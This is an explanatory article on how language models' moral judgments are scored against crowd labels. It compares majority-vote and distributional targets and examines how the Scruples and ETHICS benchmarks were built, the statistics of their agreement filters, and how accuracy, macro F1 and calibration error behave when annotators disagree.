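# Majority-vote and distributional human labels as targets for scoring the moral judgment of language models

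## Scoring a model's moral verdicts against a crowd

A moral judgment test for a language model consists of short accounts of what somebody did and the verdicts of people who read them. The model judges the same accounts, and its score measures how closely its verdicts match the readers' verdicts. Researchers use these scores to compare models and to track how moral judgment changes as models grow. However, readers often disagree. Six out of ten may call an action wrong while the other four see nothing wrong with it. Whoever builds the test then has to decide whether the model should match the answer most readers gave or the proportion of readers who gave each answer.

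### Items, annotators and votes

An item is one scenario given to both human judges and the model. An annotator is a person whose judgment of an item the researchers record, whether a paid worker or a commenter on a web forum. In one item from a dataset called Scruples, the narrator opens the door to an insurance salesperson, says "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor can speak, and closes the door. A friend thinks this was rude. All seven annotators put the salesperson in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) took the story and its votes from a section of Reddit where people describe a quarrel or a dilemma and commenters vote on who was in the wrong.

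In their notation, N_i annotators judge item i, and Y_ij of them give answer j. The fraction Y_ij / N_i estimates p_ij, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would give that answer. It is only an estimate because it uses a few commenters to represent a whole community. The median item in Scruples has eight votes.

Some tests need a single answer from the model, and others need a probability for each possible answer. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the same forum, kept the votes that called the poster's conduct acceptable or unacceptable, and had a language model rewrite each post to disguise its origin. After further filtering, they had 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 votes each. They then gave each dilemma to the model under test once for every human vote on it, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers with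 the share of "acceptable" human votes.

A score of this kind measures how well a model predicts people's moral judgments, which is different from judging well. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced the moral-judgment model Delphi, illustrates the difference with the sentences "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". If a crowd judges badly, a model could predict every vote correctly and still judge badly.

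### Summarising the votes

The majority verdict, or hard label, is the single answer that most annotators gave to an item. The label distribution, or soft label, is the share of annotators who gave each answer. In the salesperson's case the two carry the same information because nobody dissented, but when annotators disagree, only the label distribution shows how they split.

Two numbers describe how divided a crowd is. The consensus level is the share of annotators who gave the majority verdict. With two possible answers it runs from 0.5, an even split, to 1.0, unanimity. Entropy measures how evenly the votes spread over the answers, and it is zero when everyone agrees. To compute it, one multiplies each answer's share by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

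H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

For a crowd that splits 60/40, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673. The maximum for two answers is ln 2, about 0.693. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.97 here.

| Votes for "wrong" / "not wrong" | Majority verdict | Consensus level | Entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | wrong | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
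| 90 / 10 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.47 |
| 60 / 40 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.97 |
| 50 / 50 | none (tie) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |

The first three crowds have the same majority verdict, although nobody dissents in one and four people in ten do in another. Entropy rises steeply as the first dissenters appear and then flattens, so it hardly distinguishes a 60/40 split from a tie, and the consensus level does so better. Entropy is more useful when there are more than two answers, as in Scruples, where commenters can also blame everybody, blame nobody or ask for more information. It can then distinguish two items with the same consensus level if the remaining votes are concentrated on one rival answer in the first and spread over several in the second.

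An item is contested when a substantial share of annotators reject the majority verdict, but there is no standard cut-off for "substantial". *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used labels for hate speech, emotion and chatbot helpfulness. Its high-disagreement sets were made up of items on which the minority included at least two annotators and held between a third and a half of the votes, a range that includes a 60/40 split.

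### A 60/40 crowd and four models

Suppose 60% of annotators answer "wrong" on an item and 40% answer "not wrong". Four models each assign a probability to "wrong" and the remainder to "not wrong". Model A gives "wrong" 0.99, B gives it 0.90, C 0.60 and D 0.45. If each had to choose one answer, A, B and C would say "wrong" and D would say "not wrong". C's probabilities match the crowd's proportions, while A is almost certain of the majority verdict, which 40% of annotators rejected. Whether A or C scores higher depends on the answer key and on the formula used to compare the model with it.

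*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) includes a split this close on a post from the same forum, where 54% of the verdicts went against the post's author and 46% went in the author's favour. The study also coded how certain the commenters were. In the majority, 39% of comments were certain, compared with 90% in the minority. A vote tally doesn't record this difference, so even the full label distribution simplifies what a crowd thinks.

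More capable models can look like better or worse moral judges depending on the human target used to score them. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations with human answers to the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto estimated how strongly each of nine factors, such as age or the number of lives at stake, swayed a model's choices, and measured how far these estimates were from the corresponding human figures. The distance was about 21% smaller for each tenfold increase in model size. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite using a different target. Models rated the wrongness of 116 short scenes on a five-point scale, and for almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further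 from the average ratings of an American sample. Kirgis calls the result preliminary. The two studies also used different scenarios and human samples, so the choice of target may not fully explain their opposite results.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison. It took 13 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), and scored how well each model reproduced the distribution of human answers, with 100 as a perfect match. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss beyond a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which on a two-answer question means a split of roughly 76/24. Only some of the 20 datasets concern morals, so the exact point where the gain becomes a loss may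 differ for moral verdicts. Still, the same tuning would raise a model's score on a test made only of agreed questions and lower it on a test of closely split questions scored against the full distribution of answers.

### From error to information

The practice of scoring moral tests against the majority verdict comes from language-processing research. Researchers there have long paid several people to label each example, assuming that each example has one true label and that several imperfect ratings together will approximate it. On this view, disagreement is noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and attributes it to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes. If mistakes are the only source of dissent and annotators are right more often than not, majority voting is a sensible way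 to find the true label because the errors tend to cancel.

Much of the argument against this assumption concerned natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) recounts that the builders of early datasets either removed examples on which annotators disagreed or settled them by majority vote. Doubts about this practice are nearly as old as the practice itself. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, trace them to 2005, and *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) credits Aroyo and Welty with arguing in 2015 that disagreement is signal rather than noise.

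Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the noise assumption directly in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They sampled 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They reasoned that if people differ only by error, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve around the true value. For each pair, they fitted one model with a single bell curve and another that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. When the two models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted better. In 20% of the pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight.

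Most pairs did show consensus around one value, so the old assumption described the typical example fairly well but failed for a sizeable minority. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagree about isolated sentences because each reader imagines a different background. They showed some annotators single words, some full sentences and some a whole paragraph. Disagreement rose with context, from an average rating variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They treat this part of the study as exploratory, since longer texts also demand more effort and may produce more careless answers. They recommended scoring models on the full distribution of human judgments.

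Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples. One example describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and asks whether it follows that the person "is falling to safety". The original five annotators had voted three to two that it does, so the answer key said "follows". The hundred new annotators split 50–50. Language models of the time were almost perfectly accurate on examples where people agreed, but barely beat random guessing where people disagreed. The low accuracy on disputed examples is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect poor models and partly an answer key that gives one right answer to a question on which people are evenly divided.

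Lourie and colleagues applied the argument to ethics. Citing the 2019 experiment, they observe that some situations divide people while others are clear-cut, and they ask models to predict the whole distribution of votes on each of more than 32,000 forum stories. ETHICS, a benchmark from the same period that draws on the same forum, gives each story a single label. Organised competitions moved in the same direction as Lourie and colleagues. Leonardelli and colleagues run a series called Learning With Disagreements. Its first edition, in 2021, included only one subjective task, humour detection. The 2023 edition concentrated on misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, and still used a conventional accuracy-style measure alongside a distributional one. By 2025 the organisers had dropped the conventional measure. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica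 and colleagues (2025) credit a 2022 paper by Plank with the neutral term "human label variation" for this disagreement among labellers.

Even so, researchers have kept using the majority verdict. The developers of Delphi set their test answers by majority vote, even though they described their project as studying what people believe. Russo and colleagues report that earlier research on the same Reddit forum typically reduced the comments to one label, and Ni and colleagues found in 2025 that evaluations of language models still mostly checked predictions of the majority label. Some researchers now use the majority label with a warning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares models with the majority label of three annotators on each of 500 items, but cautions that such a label can hide the minority's reasons and "should not be treated as universal moral ground truth".

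## How Scruples and ETHICS turn votes into an answer key

How a benchmark's builders turn raw votes into an answer key determines what users can measure with it. If the key includes the vote count for each answer, users can score a model against either the majority verdict or the label distribution. With only one verdict per item, they can score only against that verdict, and they have to trust the builders to have removed items where the votes didn't clearly support it. Scruples, by Lourie and colleagues, and ETHICS both appeared in 2020 and draw on the same Reddit forum, r/AmItheAsshole, but Scruples provides the vote counts, while ETHICS provides only single verdicts.

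### What counts as a vote

Commenters on the forum give their verdict with one of five tags, and other readers can vote on the comments. According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), an upvote adds one to a comment's score, a downvote subtracts one, and after 18 hours a bot labels the post with the verdict of the top-scoring comment. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) reports that readers upvote comments they agree with, whereas downvotes are for off-topic remarks and spam.

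A researcher can therefore count commenters, add up upvotes or copy the verdict of the top comment. Lourie and colleagues counted commenters. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), who introduced ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, added up the upvotes on the comments supporting each verdict.

These two methods can give very different results for the same post. Suppose five commenters clear the author and three blame them. Counting commenters gives a consensus level of 0.625, so the post looks contested. If readers gave 480 upvotes to the five comments and 20 to the other three, counting upvotes gives 0.96, which is nearly unanimous. It isn't obvious which count better reflects the community. Upvotes include people who read without commenting, but a reader who upvotes several comments is counted more than once.

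### Scruples: a count for every answer

Lourie and colleagues took posts and comments dated November 2018 to April 2019 from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. They filtered out deleted posts, moderators' messages and very short texts. Posters sometimes edit a story in response to the comments, and the edits could give away the verdict. The researchers therefore used the copy that a forum bot makes of each story as first submitted, and dropped any post that lacked one.

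Scruples collected the votes by searching the comments for the forum's tags and for phrases with the same meaning. It used only direct replies to the post, on the assumption that these were more relevant and more independent than replies to other comments. When a comment contained two verdicts, the program took the first, unless a word such as "but" or "however" between them signalled a change of attitude.

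Scruples also reports a hand check of 625 sampled comments. The program that sorted comments into verdicts had an average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, of 92% across the five verdicts. It missed 22% of the requests for more information, and 9% of the comments it labeled as blaming the author did not blame the author. Errors of this size matter little for a story with hundreds of votes, but on a story with eight votes, one misread comment moves 12.5% of the votes from one verdict to another.

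The resulting dataset, the Anecdotes, is the larger part of Scruples and contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgments. The table gives the share of judgments in each class for the 2,500 stories that the researchers set aside for developing models.

| Forum tag | Meaning | Class in Scruples | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | the author is not at fault, someone else is | OTHER | 54.4% |
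| YTA | the author is at fault | AUTHOR | 29.8% |
| NAH | nobody is at fault | NOBODY | 8.9% |
| ESH | everybody is at fault | EVERYBODY | 4.8% |
| INFO | the story needs more information | INFO | 2.1% |

A few stories attracted thousands of commenters, so the average is 19 votes per story, well above the median of eight. Each entry in the dataset contains the vote counts for the five classes and the class with the most votes.

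In one Scruples entry, the author has kept quiet about a friend who is cheating on his wife. The author considers it none of their business but has started to feel bad for her. Seven commenters blamed the author and eight did not, so the hard label is OTHER by one vote. The soft label is 0.47 for AUTHOR and 0.53 for OTHER. A conventional test needs only the hard label. Lourie and colleagues used the counts to score models and to estimate the best score any model could reach.

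The smaller part of Scruples, the Dilemmas, compares actions without the surrounding story. The researchers extracted a short phrase from each post's title describing what the poster did, then paired these phrases at random. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, which action in each pair was less ethical. Five workers judged each of the 10,000 pairs, and another five judged the pairs in the development and test sets so that the researchers could estimate human performance. In one pair, the actions were expelling a man from a hobby group over his concealed gun and trying to get a date to try new foods. Three workers thought the expulsion was worse, and two thought pushing the date to try new foods was.

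Some of the disagreement in the Dilemmas may come from the random pairing. Lourie and colleagues note that the two actions often come from unrelated contexts and that often neither is clearly worse, yet each worker had to choose one. The way they selected workers, however, may have reduced disagreement. They screened candidates with MACE, a statistical method that rates a worker's reliability by how well the worker agrees with others. This removes careless people on a factual task, but on a moral task it may also remove careful people with unusual views. If so, the counts understate how much people disagree.

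### ETHICS: one verdict where people agree

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know whether models can predict widespread moral judgments, so they set out to collect unambiguous items. ETHICS has five subsets: commonsense morality, justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Paid workers wrote all the items in the last four. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a survey of 45 moral-judgment datasets, that these workers were English speakers from North America and Great Britain. Commonsense morality combines short scenarios by paid workers with long posts from the forum.

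After one worker wrote an item, other workers relabelled it, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept the item only if enough of those workers agreed. The number of workers and the agreement required varied by subset.

| Subset | What the annotators decide | Annotators per item | Rule for keeping the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality, short | whether the action is wrong | 5 | at least 4 agree |
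| Justice | whether a claim to some treatment is reasonable | 5 | at least 4 agree |
| Deontology | whether an excuse for neglecting a task is reasonable | 5 | at least 4 agree |
| Virtue ethics | whether a character shows a given trait | 3 | all 3 agree |
| Utilitarianism | which of two scenarios is more pleasant | 7 | a majority confirms the order |
| Commonsense morality, long | whether the author of the post is wrong | at least 100 forum votes | at least 95% agree |

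One deontology item is about whether someone who should walk the dog soon can refuse because they walked it yesterday. A justice item is about whether someone who sold a customer a nice truck deserves to have the customer advertise them well. The answer key contains a single verdict for each item and no record of how many annotators supported it.

This format loses very little for the long posts. At most 5% of the votes on such a post went against its label, so a model that matches the majority verdict with full confidence will also be close to the label distribution. The choice between a hard and a soft target hardly matters on these posts because the filter has already removed posts with more disagreement.

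Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 of the divided posts, on which neither side had more than 60% of the votes, and used them to test whether models are less confident where people disagree. These posts carry no label, although their votes could have supplied a distribution.

ETHICS leaves out posts with a consensus level between 0.60 and 0.95, but Scruples includes them. In one Scruples story, a stranger messages the author asking for sex, and the author agrees to be picked up at an address that turns out to be a Holocaust museum. Of 62 commenters, 38 blamed someone else, 17 blamed the author, 5 blamed everybody and 2 wanted more information. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* counts "everybody" votes against the author. Doing the same here, and leaving out the requests for information, gives a split of 63% to 37%. If upvotes had split the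 same way, the post would have been far too divided for the labelled part of ETHICS and slightly too one-sided for the unlabelled part.

Majority labels also can't be converted back into vote counts. Scruples includes the counts, so users can reduce them to majority verdicts or discard the stories on which commenters disagreed. Hendrycks and colleagues did not save the raw data for ETHICS, so users can't recover the vote shares or tell whether four or five annotators agreed on a short scenario.

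Removing disagreement is reasonable for a test of whether a model recognises uncontroversial wrongs. But it makes a high score on ETHICS weak evidence of how a model judges disputes that divide people, which are common on the forum.

### The scoring rule in ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues score every subset with 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, regardless of the model's confidence. The average loss is the error rate, or 1 minus the accuracy. In commonsense morality, each scenario counts separately. In utilitarianism, the model must rank the two scenarios in each pair correctly. Justice, deontology and virtue ethics consist of groups of related items, such as one request followed by several excuses, and a group counts as correct only if the model gets every item right.

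Guessing rarely works under the group rule, since someone who flipped a coin for each item would get a group of four right one time in 16. However, the rule also magnifies the effect of a doubtful label. If a model matches the answer key on 95% of clear items, and its errors on different items are independent, it will get 0.95⁴, or 81%, of groups of four clear items right. If one item in each group is replaced with a contested one, on which the model matches the key 60% of the time, its score falls to 0.95³ × 0.6, or 51%.

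Clausen and colleagues object to the usual practice of calling a match with the crowd "accuracy", because it treats the crowd's judgment as moral truth. They recommend "agreement" instead. Their objection is stronger for the parts of ETHICS where the crowd consisted of three to seven people.

### How contested items pass a small panel

When a rule requires at least four of five annotators (80%) to agree, a population that disagrees considerably will still often appear to agree, because five people are a small sample.

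Suppose that each annotator answers "wrong" with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k out of n annotators answer "wrong" is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For an item on which the population splits 60/40, p is 0.6, and a panel of five passes the filter in any of four ways:

- five votes for "wrong": 0.6⁵ = 0.078
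- four votes for "wrong": 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- four votes for "not wrong": 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.077
- five votes for "not wrong": 0.4⁵ = 0.010

An item on which people split 60/40 passes about 42% of the time. The panel agrees on the majority's answer 34% of the time and on the minority's answer 9% of the time, so roughly one in five of the 60/40 items that pass enters the answer key with the verdict that most people reject. If items pass only when the panel agrees on the majority's answer, the pass rate is 34%.

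The same formula gives the pass rates for other splits and for the other thresholds.

| Consensus level in the population | At least 4 of 5 agree | All 3 agree | At least 95 of 100 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 38% | 25% | practically never |
| 0.60 | 42% | 28% | less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 0.70 | 56% | 37% | about 4 in 10 billion |
| 0.80 | 74% | 52% | about 1 in 54,000 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 73% | 6% |
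| 0.95 | 98% | 86% | 62% |

A panel of five barely distinguishes a 60/40 item from an even split, and it passes three quarters of 80/20 items. Requiring three out of three is stricter at every level, but still passes more than a quarter of 60/40 items. The filter for long posts almost never passes items this disputed, but it errs in the other direction by rejecting nearly all posts with a true consensus level of 0.90 and more than a third of those at exactly 0.95.

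The rule for utilitarianism is the loosest. Seven people choosing between two scenarios always produce a majority, so the rule removes a writer's proposed ranking only when at least four of them reject it. If the population prefers one scenario 60/40, a panel of seven will confirm the writer's ranking 71% of the time when it matches the popular preference and 29% of the time when it reverses it.

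The number of contested items left in ETHICS depends on how many the workers wrote, which nobody knows. In a hypothetical case where 20% of the original items split the population 60/40 and the other 80% split it 95/5, the four-of-five rule would have halved the share of contested items, from 20% to about 10%. About 2% of the remaining items would carry the minority's answer.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* later relabelled 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each subset, and found some disagreement, with two annotators giving an item the same verdict 88% of the time. That rate would arise if every item split people about 94/6, or if 6% of the items split them 60/40 and the rest 95/5, so the average can't show how many items are seriously contested. The researchers chose items that depended on moral considerations and left out those that a reader could settle from facts or wording. Their annotators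 came from Central Europe, unlike the original workers. Both choices may have raised the level of disagreement.

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 randomly sampled items from each of the deontology, virtue ethics and utilitarianism subsets. Their labels differed from the answer key on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context to be answered correctly. Missing context is a likely source of split votes, since readers fill the gaps differently. The 19% disagreement could therefore reflect the weakness of the majority-of-seven rule, but two experts disagreeing with a label doesn't show that the public is divided over it. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also reject the benchmark's understanding of utilitarianism altogether,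 which could explain the disagreement instead.

### Votes that influence each other

All of these pass rates depend on the assumption that every annotator draws on the same underlying split of opinion and that no annotator's answer affects another's. This independence assumption is fairly safe for paid workers who label items separately, but doubtful for a forum.

Lourie and colleagues took some care to keep the votes in Scruples independent. They used only direct replies, and they point out that the forum shows the comment box above the existing comments, although users can still read those before they answer. Upvotes are less independent, because a reader can't upvote a comment without first seeing its verdict, and a comment that already ranks high attracts more readers. The 95% threshold in ETHICS applies to these upvotes.

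*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* includes an experiment showing that a vote tally alone can make people waver in their moral judgments. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas from the forum and stated their confidence. Some then saw what share of forum users had agreed and disagreed with their verdict, but none of the arguments, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the dilemmas again. Participants who had seen the split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in the control group. They wavered more often when more of the forum disagreed with them, which would tend to enlarge majorities. The experiment doesn't measure how much this happens on the forum itself, where people see individual comments and their scores and usually haven't committed to a verdict beforehand.

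A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much dependence between votes could weaken the 100-vote filter. If any two votes on a post have a correlation of r, then n votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With r at 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, 100 votes carry about as much information as nine independent ones. A 60/40 population produces nine matching votes out of nine about 1% of the time. That is far below the 42% for a panel of five, but far above one in 10¹⁵. The long posts in ETHICS are therefore probably much cleaner than the short scenarios, though less so than the binomial calculation implies.

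### Later datasets

Later datasets from the forum differ mainly in which posts they keep and whether they keep the votes. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reverses the ETHICS filter and selects the 1,000 posts with the most disagreement out of 3,272. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster and treats that comment as the correct answer. Russo and colleagues keep the full split of votes. Several of these datasets use recent posts, such as the 2,939 from early 2025 in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), to reduce the chance that a model saw them in training.

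The two answer keys from 2020 remain influential because other benchmarks copy from them. Clausen and colleagues trace most of the derived datasets in their survey back to ETHICS, Scruples or *Social Chemistry 101* (2020). *Social Chemistry 101* took about 30,000 post titles from the Scruples data but left out the community's votes. A benchmark that copies labels from ETHICS also copies any contested items that passed the panels. Without the raw votes, its builders can find those items only by asking people again.

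## Scoring against the majority verdict

Accuracy, macro F1 and expected calibration error all use the majority verdict as the right answer. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches it. Macro F1 gives each possible verdict equal weight, so that the most common one doesn't dominate the score. Expected calibration error measures the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often its answers match the majority verdict.

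### Accuracy

Let y_i be the majority verdict on item i and ŷ_i the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Over N items,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷ_i = y_i]

where the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

In the 60/40 example, models A, B and C all match the majority and score 1, so accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. Model D scores 0 because it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.45, which is below one half. Yet D's probability is 15 percentage points from the crowd's 60%, while B's is 30 points away and A's is 39.

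Accuracy also gives a 51/49 item the same weight as a 99/1 item. On a test with five items of each kind, a model that matches the majority on all the clear items and none of the close ones has an accuracy of 0.5. A model that does the reverse gets the same score, although it contradicts 99 annotators in 100 on half the test. If the tester instead compared each answer with that of a randomly chosen annotator, the first model would match 74% of the time and the second 26%. The majority verdict is also fragile on close items. If two of the 51 annotators changed their minds, the verdict would flip, and so would every model's score on that item.

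### Macro F1

A model can achieve high accuracy by always giving the most common verdict. Suppose the majority verdict is "wrong" for 20 items out of 100 and "not wrong" for the other 80. A model that always answers "not wrong" has an accuracy of 0.80, even though it misses all 20 items judged "wrong".

Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring each verdict separately. Precision is the share of the model's "wrong" answers that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's "wrong" items that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

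F1_j = 2 × correct_j / (predicted_j + actual_j)

macro F1 = (1/K) × Σ F1_j

Here K is the number of possible verdicts, correct_j is the number of items where the model and the key both give verdict j, predicted_j is the number where the model gives it, and actual_j is the number where the key gives it. The model that always answers "not wrong" has an F1 of 0.89 for that verdict and 0 for "wrong", so its macro F1 is 0.44.

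Some researchers use the name "macro F1" for a different calculation, which averages precision and recall over the verdicts first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. If a model answers "wrong" on five of the 100 items, matching the key each time, its macro F1 is 0.66 by the formula above and 0.74 by the other. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the difference can reach 0.5 and that the two formulas can rank models differently. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same formula.

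Macro F1 corrects for how often each verdict occurs, but it ignores how many annotators dissented from it, just as accuracy does.

### Models that score alike

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three leading models matched the majority label almost equally often: 0.889 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.887 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.883 for ChatGPT 5.2. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about three of the 500 items. The models may be that similar, but they could also get these scores if one were certain about every item and another were unsure about all the close ones.

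Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found that systems with similar scores against the majority verdict can differ in how closely they predict the full set of votes. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that five paid workers had rated as mild, moderate or severe bullying, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The five best systems had macro F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70. One of these was trained on majority labels, with a small fixed amount of probability moved to the other ratings, and scored 0.690. Another was trained on the workers' vote shares and scored 0.696, but its predictions were much closer to the votes, with an average total variation distance of 0.233 compared with 0.319 for the first.

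Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, found a case where the ranking of two models depends on the metric. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model often used for classification, to label the moral concerns a text expresses, such as care or fairness. On a set of Reddit posts, the version trained on majority labels had the higher macro F1 (0.730 against 0.712), but the version trained on vote shares was better at identifying which posts divided people. Its entropy had a correlation of 0.41 with the annotators' entropy, compared with 0.29 for the majority-trained version. Falk and Lapesa also scored the majority labels against each annotator's own labels. On a set of tweets, the F1 scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.75, so a model that reproduced the majority perfectly would still represent some annotators much better than others.

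### Always giving the majority answer

If a model gives the majority answer with probability q, its expected score against the majority verdict is q. On an item where annotators split 60/40, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 1.0, while one that samples its answers in the same proportions as the annotators has an expected score of 0.6.

It might seem fairer to compare the model with a randomly chosen annotator, so that the minority's votes count too. The probability of a match is then

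q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p) = (1 − p) + q × (2p − 1)

Because p is above one half, the chance of matching the annotator also rises with q and is highest when q is 1. On the 60/40 item, always answering with the majority matches the annotator 60% of the time. Proportional sampling matches 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

| Consensus level | Majority answer, against the key | Sampling, against the key | Majority answer, against a random annotator | Sampling, against a random annotator |
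|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Scoring one answer at a time creates the incentive to give the majority answer, no matter whose judgment each answer is compared with. The incentive disappears only if the tester compares the model's overall mix of answers with the mix of votes. On a hundred items where annotators split 60/40, a model that always gives the majority answer never gives the answer that 40% of annotators chose.

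Russo and colleagues compared mixes of answers in this way for ten models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word, and at 1 it samples words according to their probabilities. They report that all ten models were further from the human votes at temperature 0. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the gap was 0.41 at temperature 0 and 0.29 at temperature 1.

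Sampling verdicts in proportion to human votes isn't the better policy for every use. When people split 60/40 on a case, a model that sampled would give four in ten users the less popular verdict, and a user who asked once would see only that verdict.

Training can create the same incentive. Ni and colleagues say that language models are optimised to predict majority labels, especially after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that match an answer key.

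A model trained this way can outscore the people whose votes made the answer key without having better judgment than they do, by siding with the majority more consistently. On items that split annotators 60/40, a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority 60% of the time, the same rate as a model that samples its answers in those proportions. When Bisharat and colleagues scored each worker against the majority of the other four, the average macro F1 was 0.53, well below the best systems' 0.68 to 0.70. The comparison is slightly uneven because the systems were scored against the majority of all five.

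### Expected calibration error

Accuracy and macro F1 use only the model's top answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) also uses the probability the model gives that answer, called its confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and their paper *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made ECE a common way to check calibration.

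To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on. For each bin B_m, the tester finds the average confidence and the accuracy, and takes the absolute difference. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose one bin holds 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 80 of them match the key. Another bin holds 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, and 60 of them match. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

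Suppose a long test contains only 60/40 items, and each of the four models assigns a fixed probability to the majority answer on every item.

| Model | Probability of majority answer | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer | ECE | Distance from the crowd's 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

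Among the three models that match the majority verdict, those closer to the human split have a higher ECE. Model C reports the split exactly and has an ECE of 0.40, while Model A is almost certain of a verdict that 40% of people reject and has an ECE of 0.01.

### The oracle argument

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this is a general fault. They start from the requirement that a model that predicts the human label distribution exactly should have no calibration error. They then imagine an oracle that outputs this distribution for every item.

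The oracle's top answer is by definition the majority verdict, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence on each item is the consensus level, which is below 1 wherever anyone dissents. Every bin therefore shows a gap, and the gaps add up to

ECE of the oracle = 1 − average consensus level

The oracle can remove this error only by predicting with certainty on items where people disagree, which would make its predictions false. Baan and colleagues found the same problem with a finer version of the measure that checks calibration separately for each possible answer.

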